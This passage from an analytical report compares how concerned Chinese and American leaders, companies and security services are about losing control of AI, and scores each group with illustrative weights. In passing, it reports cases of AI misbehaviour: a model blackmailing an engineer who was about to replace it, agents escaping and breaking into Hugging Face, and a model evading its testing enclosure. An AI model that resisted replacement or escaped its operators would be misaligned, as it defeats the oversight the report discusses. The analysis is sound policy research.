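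The blog says this could put AI beyond human control and describes two protections Tang has proposed. One is to build ethics and law into a model's training instead of adding filters afterwards. The other is to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, to find out which parts of a model produce its decisions. Zhipu could afford a programme of that size, since it had announced a share sale worth about HK$31 billion two days before the letter.

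Tang kept raising the subject. In November he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). He also said that making it safe would require international cooperation (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). He gets a 3, mainly for the planned research. Outsiders could check the size of that research if Zhipu published its spending. Like Amodei, he is building the kind of system he warns about. Tang, the most outspoken Chinese company leader, is also a professor at Tsinghua University, so he partly belongs to the scientists' group.

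The other leaders have left much less to score:

- **DeepSeek:** Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public. His company's June recruitment notice said that humanity was on the eve of AGI. Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, told a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he was talking mainly about jobs.
- **Alibaba:** Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the real goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. He presented this as an opportunity, at an event for customers.
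- **Tencent:** Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. In June he dismissed worries about Tencent falling behind and called the race a "long-term game", as Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, reports.
- **Moonshot:** Yang Zhilin, the founder, is not known for any public statement about losing control of AI.

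The leaders of these four companies get no score because a recruitment notice or a talk to cloud customers is not a clear occasion to discuss loss of control.

Staff at Chinese companies have not published anything like "Pacing the Frontier". The closest was a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, which spread widely in September. In Zhang's translation, Liu complains that he had to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. An American signer could have made the same complaint. But Liu's main fear was that a few companies, above all Anthropic, would keep the best AI for themselves, and he wanted to make powerful AI cheap and open. His position is closer to Zuckerberg's than to Gao's. He also cut short a passage about communism, saying he was worried about the censors.

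### Human-level AI without superintelligence

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". To be "pilled" is to be convinced of something, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. On this view, Chinese leaders expect the first but do not take the second seriously.

How capable executives expect AI to become could explain a good deal about how much they worry about losing control of it. An executive who expects AI to be about as capable as a good engineer can plan to manage it as companies manage engineers, with permissions, checks and the option of dismissal. Those methods look much weaker against a system that can outwit the people who check it.

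Part of the suggestion is well supported. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not even AGI-pilled. The events of 2026 make that view hard to defend in the case of the companies. The evidence against it includes DeepSeek's notice, Tang's plan, and a promise by Yan Junjie of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, to take no salary until his company achieved AGI.

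The second half is shakier. Wu named superintelligence as Alibaba's goal a year before jacquesthibs wrote. He may have been using a fashionable word to sell cloud computing, but American executives also use it to sell things. Tang's self-training plan describes the way many researchers expect AI to pass human level. Yao's remark is ambiguous, since he might have called the idea plain because he thinks it trivial or because he thinks it obviously correct.

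Belief in superintelligence is also a poor predictor of fear of it. Zuckerberg talks about superintelligence constantly and scores 0. Amodei's botnet, however, requires only a large group of agents that are very good at hacking and don't stop when they should, so a Chinese executive who expected nothing beyond human-level AI would still have good reason to worry about it.

### Comparing what the companies do

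Some of the best evidence about the quieter companies comes from their conduct. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. Other Chinese companies later signed the more ambiguous domestic pledge of December 2024.

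Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks by the February 2025 deadline. xAI published a draft that month and a final version in August. Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had not published one by the end of 2025. A framework is not always evidence of concern about losing control, however. Meta's 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are mainly misuse risks. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down.

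American companies also began publishing tests for loss of control earlier than Chinese companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model, placed in a fictional office, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. To show how little Chinese companies had been publishing, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. The measure is harsh because it counts early and minor models for which few developers anywhere would have written a report.

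Chinese practice changed in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Such an assessment is most useful before release, because DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

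Other recent steps are harder to count as evidence of worry about losing control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu ran security reviews and released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Moonshot and Zhipu gave up some ability or time, but possibly to prevent misuse. Alibaba may have kept its model closed because selling access earns more than giving it away.

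When the government delays an American company's work, the company has not made a sacrifice. Axios reports that officials worried about cyberattacks improvised restrictions twice in the summer of 2026, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the military's use of its models, so it doesn't raise Amodei's score here either.

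The best-known outside rating is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades each company on subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In July 2025 Anthropic received the top grade, a C+, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. By December the two Chinese companies had risen to a D, the same grade as Meta and xAI.

| Company | Leader's score | Relevant conduct | Index grade, December 2025 |
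|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Promised outside evaluators permanent access | C+ |
| OpenAI | 4, narrowly | Paused some training after its agents escaped | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Framework covers resistance to shutdown | C |
| xAI | 3 | Published its final framework six months late | D |
| Meta | 0 | 2025 framework mainly covered misuse | D |
| Zhipu | 3 | Missed the Seoul deadline; later released weights in stages | D |
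| DeepSeek | None | Hired outsiders to test for escape from control | D |
| Alibaba | None | Kept its strongest model closed | D- |
| Tencent | None | Published outside tests of frontier risks | Not graded |
| Moonshot | None | Reduced a model's hacking ability | Not graded |

Three American developers got better grades than everyone else, but the other American developers were level with Zhipu and DeepSeek. A report would therefore find a large national difference if it compared only Anthropic with DeepSeek, and none if it compared Meta with Zhipu.

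The index also rewards companies for publishing information, so DeepSeek's unpublished tests would earn it little credit. The institute cautioned in July 2025 that self-governance and information sharing were less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated AI, which left less for companies to do voluntarily. No company in either country scored above a D in either 2025 edition for existential safety, the part of the index closest to loss of control.

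Outsiders can avoid the problem of secrecy by testing the models themselves. In November 2025 Concordia AI launched a platform that runs the same tests on American and Chinese models, including some related to loss of control. Thorbecke also describes a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape control. These tests measure how risky the models are, not how worried their developers were, since a careful company can build a dangerous model and a careless one can build a model that is safe because it is weak.

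### Where words and conduct part

OpenAI has changed what it says about safety more than how fast it releases models. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which admirers called a "generational leap" towards AGI. This isn't quite hypocrisy, because "for much longer" allows for one more release. But Pachocki's statement will be much harder to defend if OpenAI keeps releasing models at the same speed through 2027.

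The common argument that no company can slow down alone without falling too far behind may be true, but it also means that a company that greatly fears losing control of AI could act in almost any way. OpenAI's pause in training is valuable evidence because its rivals did not pause.

Tencent's chief scientist talks about self-improving AI as ordinary engineering, yet the company published more about frontier risks than any large Chinese rival had. A researcher who relied on interviews would have missed those publications. DeepSeek's leader is even quieter, but his company paid outsiders to look for the danger he doesn't discuss.

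Zhipu has not yet done all it said it would. It signed an international pledge in 2024 but missed the deadline, and it has not yet carried out its plan to spend heavily on understanding its models.

### Why the Americans are louder

Among Americans with real power, company heads may be the most worried about losing control of AI. Amodei, Altman and Musk all score at least 3, while Trump scored 1 in November and Johnson and Bessent score 2. Obernolte and Trahan also reach 3, but they need hundreds of votes to act, whereas Amodei can delay a model largely on his own authority. In China, Tang is the only company leader with a score. The difference could have at least three explanations.

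Chinese leaders may simply be less afraid of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says many in Beijing are confident that the state could deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. An executive who shared that confidence would have little reason to give speeches about losing control. But the confidence is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies publishing their model weights, because Beijing cannot shut down copies running abroad.

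Political limits could also keep worried executives quiet. Lee argues that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking content rules, which can immediately endanger their business, than about distant catastrophes. But Xi says that AI must stay under human control, and Tang has suffered no known penalty for discussing the danger. Executives can apparently name the risk, but asking for a slowdown would take more courage after the foreign ministry had dismissed the idea and while the government was pressing everyone to adopt AI. Politics therefore explains the lack of Chinese calls to slow down better than it explains the lack of Chinese warnings. Sheehan and Zhuang found that some influential people in China's AI policy community showed more interest in pacing in conversation than the official reaction suggested, and the same may be true of some company heads.

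The third explanation is distance from the frontier. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported in June that Anthropic saw its Mythos model edging closer to recursive self-improvement while Chinese developers were trying to close the gap. The leading company meets new dangers first. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", because the agents were his company's. A company that is behind may also see caution as something to leave for later. But distance can't be the whole explanation, since Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies behind the leaders and reached opposite conclusions.

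These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If distance is the main cause, Chinese company leaders should sound more alarmed as their models reach the abilities that frightened Amodei and Altman. If politics is the main cause, they should speak up when Beijing signals that it is safe to do so, whatever their models can do. The new Chinese safety reports of autumn 2026 fit both explanations, because they appeared as Chinese models were improving and soon after officials had added loss-of-control risks to the third version of the national safety framework. A serious escape by a model from a Chinese company's own computers would make it easier to tell which explanation is right. Kimi K3's evasion of its British testing enclosure was a smaller event in an outside laboratory, and Moonshot's founder could let it pass without comment.

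## Military and security services

Intelligence officers and soldiers would probably be among the first officials to notice if an AI system escaped from a company's computers and began attacking other computers. But these services publish less about AI than any other group in this comparison, and when they write about "control", they often mean something other than keeping AI from escaping human control.

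### Three fears behind one word

Security officials use "control" for at least three different fears:

- **An AI system escapes its operators.** An army unit tells an AI agent to probe its own network for weaknesses, and the agent copies itself to other machines and carries on after the unit orders it to stop. This is loss of control as defined at the start.
- **Commanders lose control of weapons or escalation.** A drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, or two countries' warning systems react to each other faster than officers can step in. Every machine may be working as its designers intended.
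- **A government loses control of society.** Faked videos of a bank failure set off a panic, or automated accounts organise a protest. People are using the AI, and what the government fears is what those people will do.

The second fear can turn into the first. If combat becomes so fast that officers approve whatever the software recommends, and no army dares to be the first to slow down, the result is a passive loss of control. A single faulty missile does not count as loss of control, because the army can stop using that type of missile.

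Even the exact words "loss of control" can mislead. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy hijacks the weapon. When Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the UN, urged caution about military AI in September 2026, he described the second fear, that of strategic miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported.

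### Chen Yixin's six risks

State security minister Chen Yixin published his essay on AI on September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Chen's Chinese text lists six risks in this order:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it faster to find software flaws and turn them into weapons.
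3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive data to foreign products.
4. **Foreign monopoly.** Certain countries use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. **Warfare.** Whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative in battle.

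Most of these risks have a human adversary. The first is the fear of losing control of society. The fifth comes closest to the passive form of loss of control, because it concerns machines making decisions for which nobody is accountable. But Chen presents it as a problem that legislators need to catch up with, and does not suggest that people might be unable to take those decisions back. In the sixth, he describes AI moving from a supporting role to a key one in the recent war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and warns of falling behind rather than of escalation.

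When discussing cyberattacks, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen cited their abilities without alleging that anyone had used either against China. Chen also wrote that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "AI versus AI", but the actors in his next sentence are "some countries and organizations" that can now find flaws in bulk and link them into an attack. He fears what Americans might do with Mythos and does not discuss there whether it might act on its own.

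The list doesn't mention that OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, though this would have given a Chinese security minister an easy way to criticise American AI. Perhaps Chen doesn't think of AI as something that can escape. Or he may have avoided the subject because it would have supported Amodei's case for a slowdown, which the foreign ministry was dismissing, or because the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a British testing environment in August.

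The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the essay never mentions human extinction. It takes social stability to be Chen's main concern. That interpretation fits the first risk well, but the second, third, fourth and sixth risks are mainly about foreign rivals, and a democratic government's spy chief might list several of them too.

The order of the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen puts political threats first on other subjects too. In a September 2025 article on cybersecurity, he listed political infiltration, cyberattacks, espionage and the spread of terrorism, according to China Daily. His April 2026 editorial in the Party journal *Qiushi* covered threats to China in general. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) gives the editorial's first category as foreign-backed subversion and its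 last as the great-power contest over technology. Counter-espionage and related "political security" tasks have become prominent parts of the ministry's work under Xi, according to an essay in the journal China Leadership Monitor. Chen's ordering therefore reflects his ministry's work at least as much as his fears about AI.

The ministry's other warnings are similar. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reports a post on the ministry's public WeChat account about disinformation, stolen data and ideological confrontation. Such posts teach citizens to watch for spies, so they would be unlikely to discuss an AI with goals of its own. Li (2026), in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, gives a more analytical view from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign specialists generally link to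 the ministry. Li treats Mythos as a startling breakthrough, but his stated worry is that power will become concentrated in a few technology giants and intensify the rivalry between states.

Chen's proposed remedies also suggest that runaway AI was not his main worry. According to China Daily, he asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, research on chips and software, and faster lawmaking. The platform might detect a rogue agent, but it would be just as useful for tracking rumours. He also objected to closed models. Open models do help defenders. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. But developers cannot recall open models after releasing them, so someone who feared losing control of AI would have reason to hesitate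 before recommending them.

Chen's list of six risks scores 0 on the concern scale because it leaves out loss of control, even though an essay about the risks of AI is a clear occasion to discuss it. The list is a better guide to his own priorities than the essay's opening, where he restated Xi's positions in eight points, as ministers are expected to. Someone who reads more into the fifth risk could defend a score of 1.

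The score applies to Chen and his ministry and should not be extended to Chinese security policy as a whole. Martin reports that the day after Chen's essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released the new version of its safety framework, which identifies "loss of control" as a core risk. Beijing may have made the regulator responsible for that risk and Chen's ministry responsible for threats from hostile foreigners.

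### Chinese military writing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own newspaper, universities and journals, so outsiders have more to read from it than from the Ministry of State Security, but they still need to check who wrote each text. In July 2026 the PLA's news site carried *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen awareness of risk and ensure safety and controllability"), which says China wants to stop AI from slipping out of control and harming human wellbeing. Four reporters from Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote it to explain Xi's speech in Shanghai, and the first dangers they describe are biased algorithms, information bubbles and misused data. The military's editors would have repeated the leader's message whatever they thought of it, so the article doesn't show whether they are worried about losing control of AI.

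A statement from China's defence ministry is better evidence. In March 2026 its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, criticised the American military's push for unrestricted use of AI. He said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies risked "technological runaway", and that the world of *The Terminator*, a film in which a military AI turns on the people who built it, could one day become real. Jiang gets a 1 because he named the danger among several others. However, he was criticising American conduct and announced no limit on China's own forces.

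*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), by Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined Chinese-language journal articles written by Chinese defence specialists for each other. It found widespread concern about strategic stability and unintended escalation. For example, an AI system that makes it easier to find an enemy's nuclear submarines might tempt one side to strike first. This concern differs from fear of losing control of AI, because it would remain even if every system obeyed its orders perfectly.

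Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. The writers complained of poor military data, weak networks, inadequate testing and AI that commanders could not fully trust. Such complaints are weak evidence that they feared losing control of AI. An officer who says that a target-recognition program fails in fog usually wants more military AI, with better sensors and more training data. A writer who feared that the program might deceive its operators would have reason to want less of it, at least until someone could test for deception.

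Some military writers have come closer to the first fear. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for the human mind. One of them, Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College, predicted that people would have to give most decisions to machines. This is the passive form of loss of control, although he was forecasting a change that armies would have to prepare for, not calling for its prevention. Kania selected revealing texts from open publications, so her report shows that the idea existed in the PLA but not how many officers held it.

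The *PLA Daily* has also carried more practical warnings. A July 2025 article on humanoid robots said that faulty machines could kill indiscriminately, and called for research into the ethical and legal problems. It too treated the faults as something to fix by building better robots.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk and two CSET colleagues, examines 343 AI-related equipment contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and systems for analysing intelligence and predicting equipment failures. The contracts show that worries about trust had not stopped the PLA from adopting AI, but the worries may have been sincere, since a navy can distrust an autonomous boat and still want to test one.

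These samples all predate the escapes of 2026, and they over-represent people who write articles for a living. Many of these writers teach or do research at military institutes, which need funding and have to fit their arguments to official priorities. Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security*, for example, begins with the Party leadership's call to use technology to strengthen national security. A commander with doubts about a secret weapon would put them in a classified report, which these samples wouldn't include. PLA journal writers as a group therefore get no score.

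The Party's insistence on "absolute leadership" over the armed forces is not enough to predict how much machine autonomy the PLA will accept. Chinese generals might resist giving a machine any freedom to act because of this principle, but a Party that doubts its junior officers could also prefer software that follows orders from the centre.

China's diplomats gave a fair description of a weapon out of control in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. The five features it listed included the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, and "evolution", meaning that it learns on its own and expands its functions beyond what people expected. But a ban covering only weapons with all five features would apply to almost nothing that an army would want to buy.

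### The Pentagon's rules and its new strategy

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the department can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

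The 2023 version also repeats ethical principles from 2020, including one that the military must be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. The directive gets a 2, the same as China's 2026 guidelines for AI agents. Both say that people should be able to intervene, and both seem to be aimed more at faulty systems than at ones that resist. Outsiders can't check how well the Pentagon follows its rule, because most of the reviews are secret.

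In the AI strategy he signed in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" military that receives the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also said the department must accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, so the risks of imperfect alignment include loss of control as well as many smaller failures.

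Hegseth's strategy scores 1. In it, he acknowledges the risk but ranks it below the risk of delay, much as Vice President JD Vance did when he said that China might not pause. Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half in May 2025. He said the cut would save money, so it is weak evidence of his view of AI, but it left fewer people to check whether systems misbehave.

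Career staff and officers do most of the work of applying the directive, which has lasted through administrations of both parties, but the strategy comes from a political appointee and could be dropped when he leaves.

Serving officers seldom discuss runaway AI in public. One exception was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force. In 2023 he told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from hitting targets. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. His talk still shows that an officer responsible for testing AI took active loss of control seriously enough to teach others about it. The embarrassment that followed gave his colleagues a reason to avoid discussing the subject in public.

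### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In his strategy, Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI companies. Anthropic, which had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, refused to allow two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026, to drop the restrictions, but Amodei refused.

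President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a category normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the designation.

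This dispute is weak evidence that Anthropic fears losing control of AI and that the Pentagon does not, though people sometimes cite it as proof of both. The surveillance restriction concerns a government that has too much control over society, which is roughly the reverse of Chen's first risk. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone, which is the second fear, that a machine will kill the wrong people by mistake. Pentagon officials argued mainly about authority, saying that the law already limited what the military could do and that a private company should not have a veto over its operations. Someone could hold that view and still be very worried about rogue AI.

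Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, sided with Anthropic on weapons. He wrote that no large language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. His opinion suggests that some career officers are more cautious than Hegseth, but retired officers can speak far more freely than serving ones, and those who speak out may not be typical.

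### American intelligence agencies

The Annual Threat Assessment is the best public guide to what American intelligence agencies fear. Career analysts largely write it, and a political appointee presents it to Congress. The 2025 edition discussed AI mostly as a tool that China and other adversaries could use for influence campaigns, cyberattacks and military advantage. Chen also wrote about AI in the hands of enemies. Spy agencies exist to watch for such enemies, so neither document shows much about what either country's analysts think of AI that has no human enemy behind it.

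Technical staff have been more direct. In spring 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Among other problems, it warns that an agent may pursue its goal in ways its designers did not intend, and it advises organisations to limit what agents can reach and keep their actions reversible. Within weeks, China's regulators issued guidelines for agents with similar advice. Both documents score 2. Among people who secure computer systems for a living, there is almost no difference between the two countries.

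The same allies later warned of a different risk. In June, according to Martin, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of those five countries) said that frontier AI could reshape cyber operations within months rather than years. Chen made nearly the same point in September. Both sides agree that AI makes hackers more dangerous, and each is thinking mainly of the other's hackers.

### Agreements on human control

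On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. Both statements support human control over military decisions, but neither shows a shared concern about AI escaping human control.

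China's agreement to the Lima statement in November 2024 was a small diplomatic success for the United States. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia that May to do the same. But the statement required no change in American policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop". China is also not known to have given up any planned system.

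Leaders also have reasons unrelated to runaway AI to want human control of nuclear weapons. Neither Biden nor Xi would want to give up the most important decision a leader can make. They also have reason to fear ordinary computer errors. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm.

The commitment would also do little against a system that was out of control. If an AI agent got into an early-warning network and fed it false signals of an attack, a president who ordered a launch in response would still meet the Lima statement's requirement that a human make the decision. The statement does not set out how to ensure that the information reaching that person is true.

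Bessent's wording covers more weapons but requires less human control. An officer who approves 300 targets in an hour, all chosen by software, would count as "involved". The claim also rests mainly on his account of the meeting. The two governments have been reluctant to accept more detailed language offered by other countries. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China declined.

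The table shows what each statement concerns and how it scores on AI escaping control.

| Source | Main fear | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin's six risks (2026) | Subversion, hackers and foreign rivals | 0 |
| Jiang Bin, defence ministry (2026) | American weapons that algorithms control | 1 |
| PLA journal writers | Unreliable systems; escalation | None |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons that malfunction or attack the wrong target | 2 |
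| Hegseth's AI strategy (2026) | Moving too slowly | 1 |
| NSA, CISA and allies on agents (2026) | Agents that exceed their instructions | 2 |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | Machines deciding on nuclear use | None |
| Bessent on Shenzhen (2026) | Machines making military decisions | None |

### What the services keep secret

The American side scores slightly higher in that table, but the difference could easily come from what each country publishes. The only Chinese intelligence official included is a minister writing for a broad audience, whereas the American entries include technical guidance from the NSA. Nobody outside the Ministry of State Security knows whether its engineers have written similar guidance for internal use. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) describes Chen's April editorial as "lengthy", but even a long editorial is a small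 sample of the ministry's views. The classified parts of the US Annual Threat Assessment could also discuss loss of control at length or not at all.

Either service could matter more than its public record suggests. If an escaped American agent broke into Chinese power companies, Chen's ministry would help decide whether this was an accident or an attack. It could easily conclude that it was an attack, since Chen's essay already describes American models as a threat to China's critical infrastructure. American agencies have warned about Chinese hackers for years and could make the same mistake about a Chinese model. The two governments' new incident channel would help only if the officials receiving a report were willing to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. Analysts who had studied how AI systems escape would find that easier to accept, but neither country has said how many such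 analysts it employs.

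## Combining the groups: a worked example

Giving each country a single number requires deciding how much each group's worry should count. With the scores used here, China looks more worried if the question is about a national agreement, the United States looks more worried if it is about how companies behave, and the two countries tie if every group counts equally. All the numbers are illustrative, since the concern scores simplify the ones in earlier sections and the weights are guesses.

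### The formula

For one decision, a country's score is the sum of each group's concern multiplied by its influence weight, meaning its share of say over that decision:

score = (concern of group 1 × its weight) + (concern of group 2 × its weight) + …

gap = China's score − America's score

Each country's weights add up to 1, so its score stays on the 0-to-4 concern scale and does not rise just because the country has more groups. A positive gap means China looks more worried, and a negative one means the United States does.

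Political scientists use a similar formula to predict European Union laws. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, describes their "compromise model", which predicts a law by averaging what the participants want, with each participant weighted by its power multiplied by how much it cares about the issue. The influence weight here also combines power and interest, so a powerful group that takes no interest in a decision should get a low weight for it.

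The compromise model averages what people want, while the gap formula averages how worried they are, so a country's score does not predict what it will agree to. For example, JD Vance seemed to take the danger seriously in 2025 but doubted that the United States could pause, because China might not.

The example uses four groups:

| Group | China | United States, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National leader | 2 | 0 |
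| Scientists | 3 | 3 |
| Companies | 1 | 3 |
| Security services | 1 | 1 |

Trump's 0 is based on repeated statements. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three occasions in three days on which he pushed back against calls for AI safety rules. The Chinese companies' 1 is much less certain, because Tang Jie of Zhipu was the only Chinese company leader with enough on record to score. He got a 3, so the 1 is a guess about the quieter companies. The example leaves out legislators and civilian regulators because Chinese deputies and American federal regulators have no score.

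### Three sets of weights

With equal weights, each group counts for 0.25. China's score is (2 + 3 + 1 + 1) × 0.25 = 1.75, and America's is (0 + 3 + 3 + 1) × 0.25 = 1.75. The gap is zero, although the two leaders are two steps apart and so are the two sets of companies.

However, equal weights do not describe any real decision. For a national agreement on AI, suppose the leader has a weight of 0.7 and the other groups have 0.1 each. The leader's weight is below 1 because advisers, companies and officials affect what he asks for and what he thinks is possible.

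- China: (2 × 0.7) + (3 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.1) = 1.9
- United States: (0 × 0.7) + (3 × 0.1) + (3 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.1) = 0.7

The gap is +1.2. For company decisions, such as whether to delay a model, suppose instead that the companies have a weight of 0.7 and the other groups 0.1 each.

- China: (2 × 0.1) + (3 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.1) = 1.3
- United States: (0 × 0.1) + (3 × 0.1) + (3 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.1) = 2.5

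Now the gap is −1.2, the same size in the other direction, and nobody's opinion has changed.

| Decision | Weights | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.25 each | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| National agreement | Leader 0.7, others 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | +1.2 |
| Company practice | Companies 0.7, others 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | −1.2 |

The results are symmetrical for a simple reason. Scientists score the same in both countries, and so do security services, so neither group affects the gap as long as both countries use the same weights. China is two steps ahead on leaders, and the United States is two steps ahead on companies. The formula therefore shrinks to:

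gap = 2 × (leader's weight − companies' weight)

With these scores, two people who disagree about which country is more worried may only be disagreeing about whether presidents or companies have more say.

The result for a national agreement also depends heavily on Trump's score. He sounded less dismissive on November 19. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports his comment that both leaders backed safety regulations, although Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared the same day. "Safety" could mean protection from hackers as easily as from runaway AI, so a range of 0 to 1 is fairer than either number alone.

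If Trump scores 1, America's score for a national agreement rises from 0.7 to 1.4, and the gap falls from +1.2 to +0.5. A one-point change in one person's score therefore removes more than half the gap. If he scores 2, which was defensible for his "too super" remark, America's score is 2.1 and the gap becomes −0.2. So a headline comparing Chinese and American elites could reverse depending on how someone interprets that remark.

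### A gap that comes from sampling

Researchers can choose how much weight to give each group and state those weights openly. Any sample that combines groups also weights them, as in the earlier example of fifty professors and five ministers, but researchers often don't notice.

Suppose a researcher meets Chinese scientists at conferences and follows American politicians in the news. The Chinese sample is 80% scientists and 20% national leaders, and the American sample is the reverse. If everyone scores the same as their group in the table above, the averages are:

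- China: (3 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.2) = 2.8
- United States: (3 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6

The gap is 2.2, larger than any in the previous table. Some of it is real, because Xi scored higher than Trump, and the rest is a composition effect.

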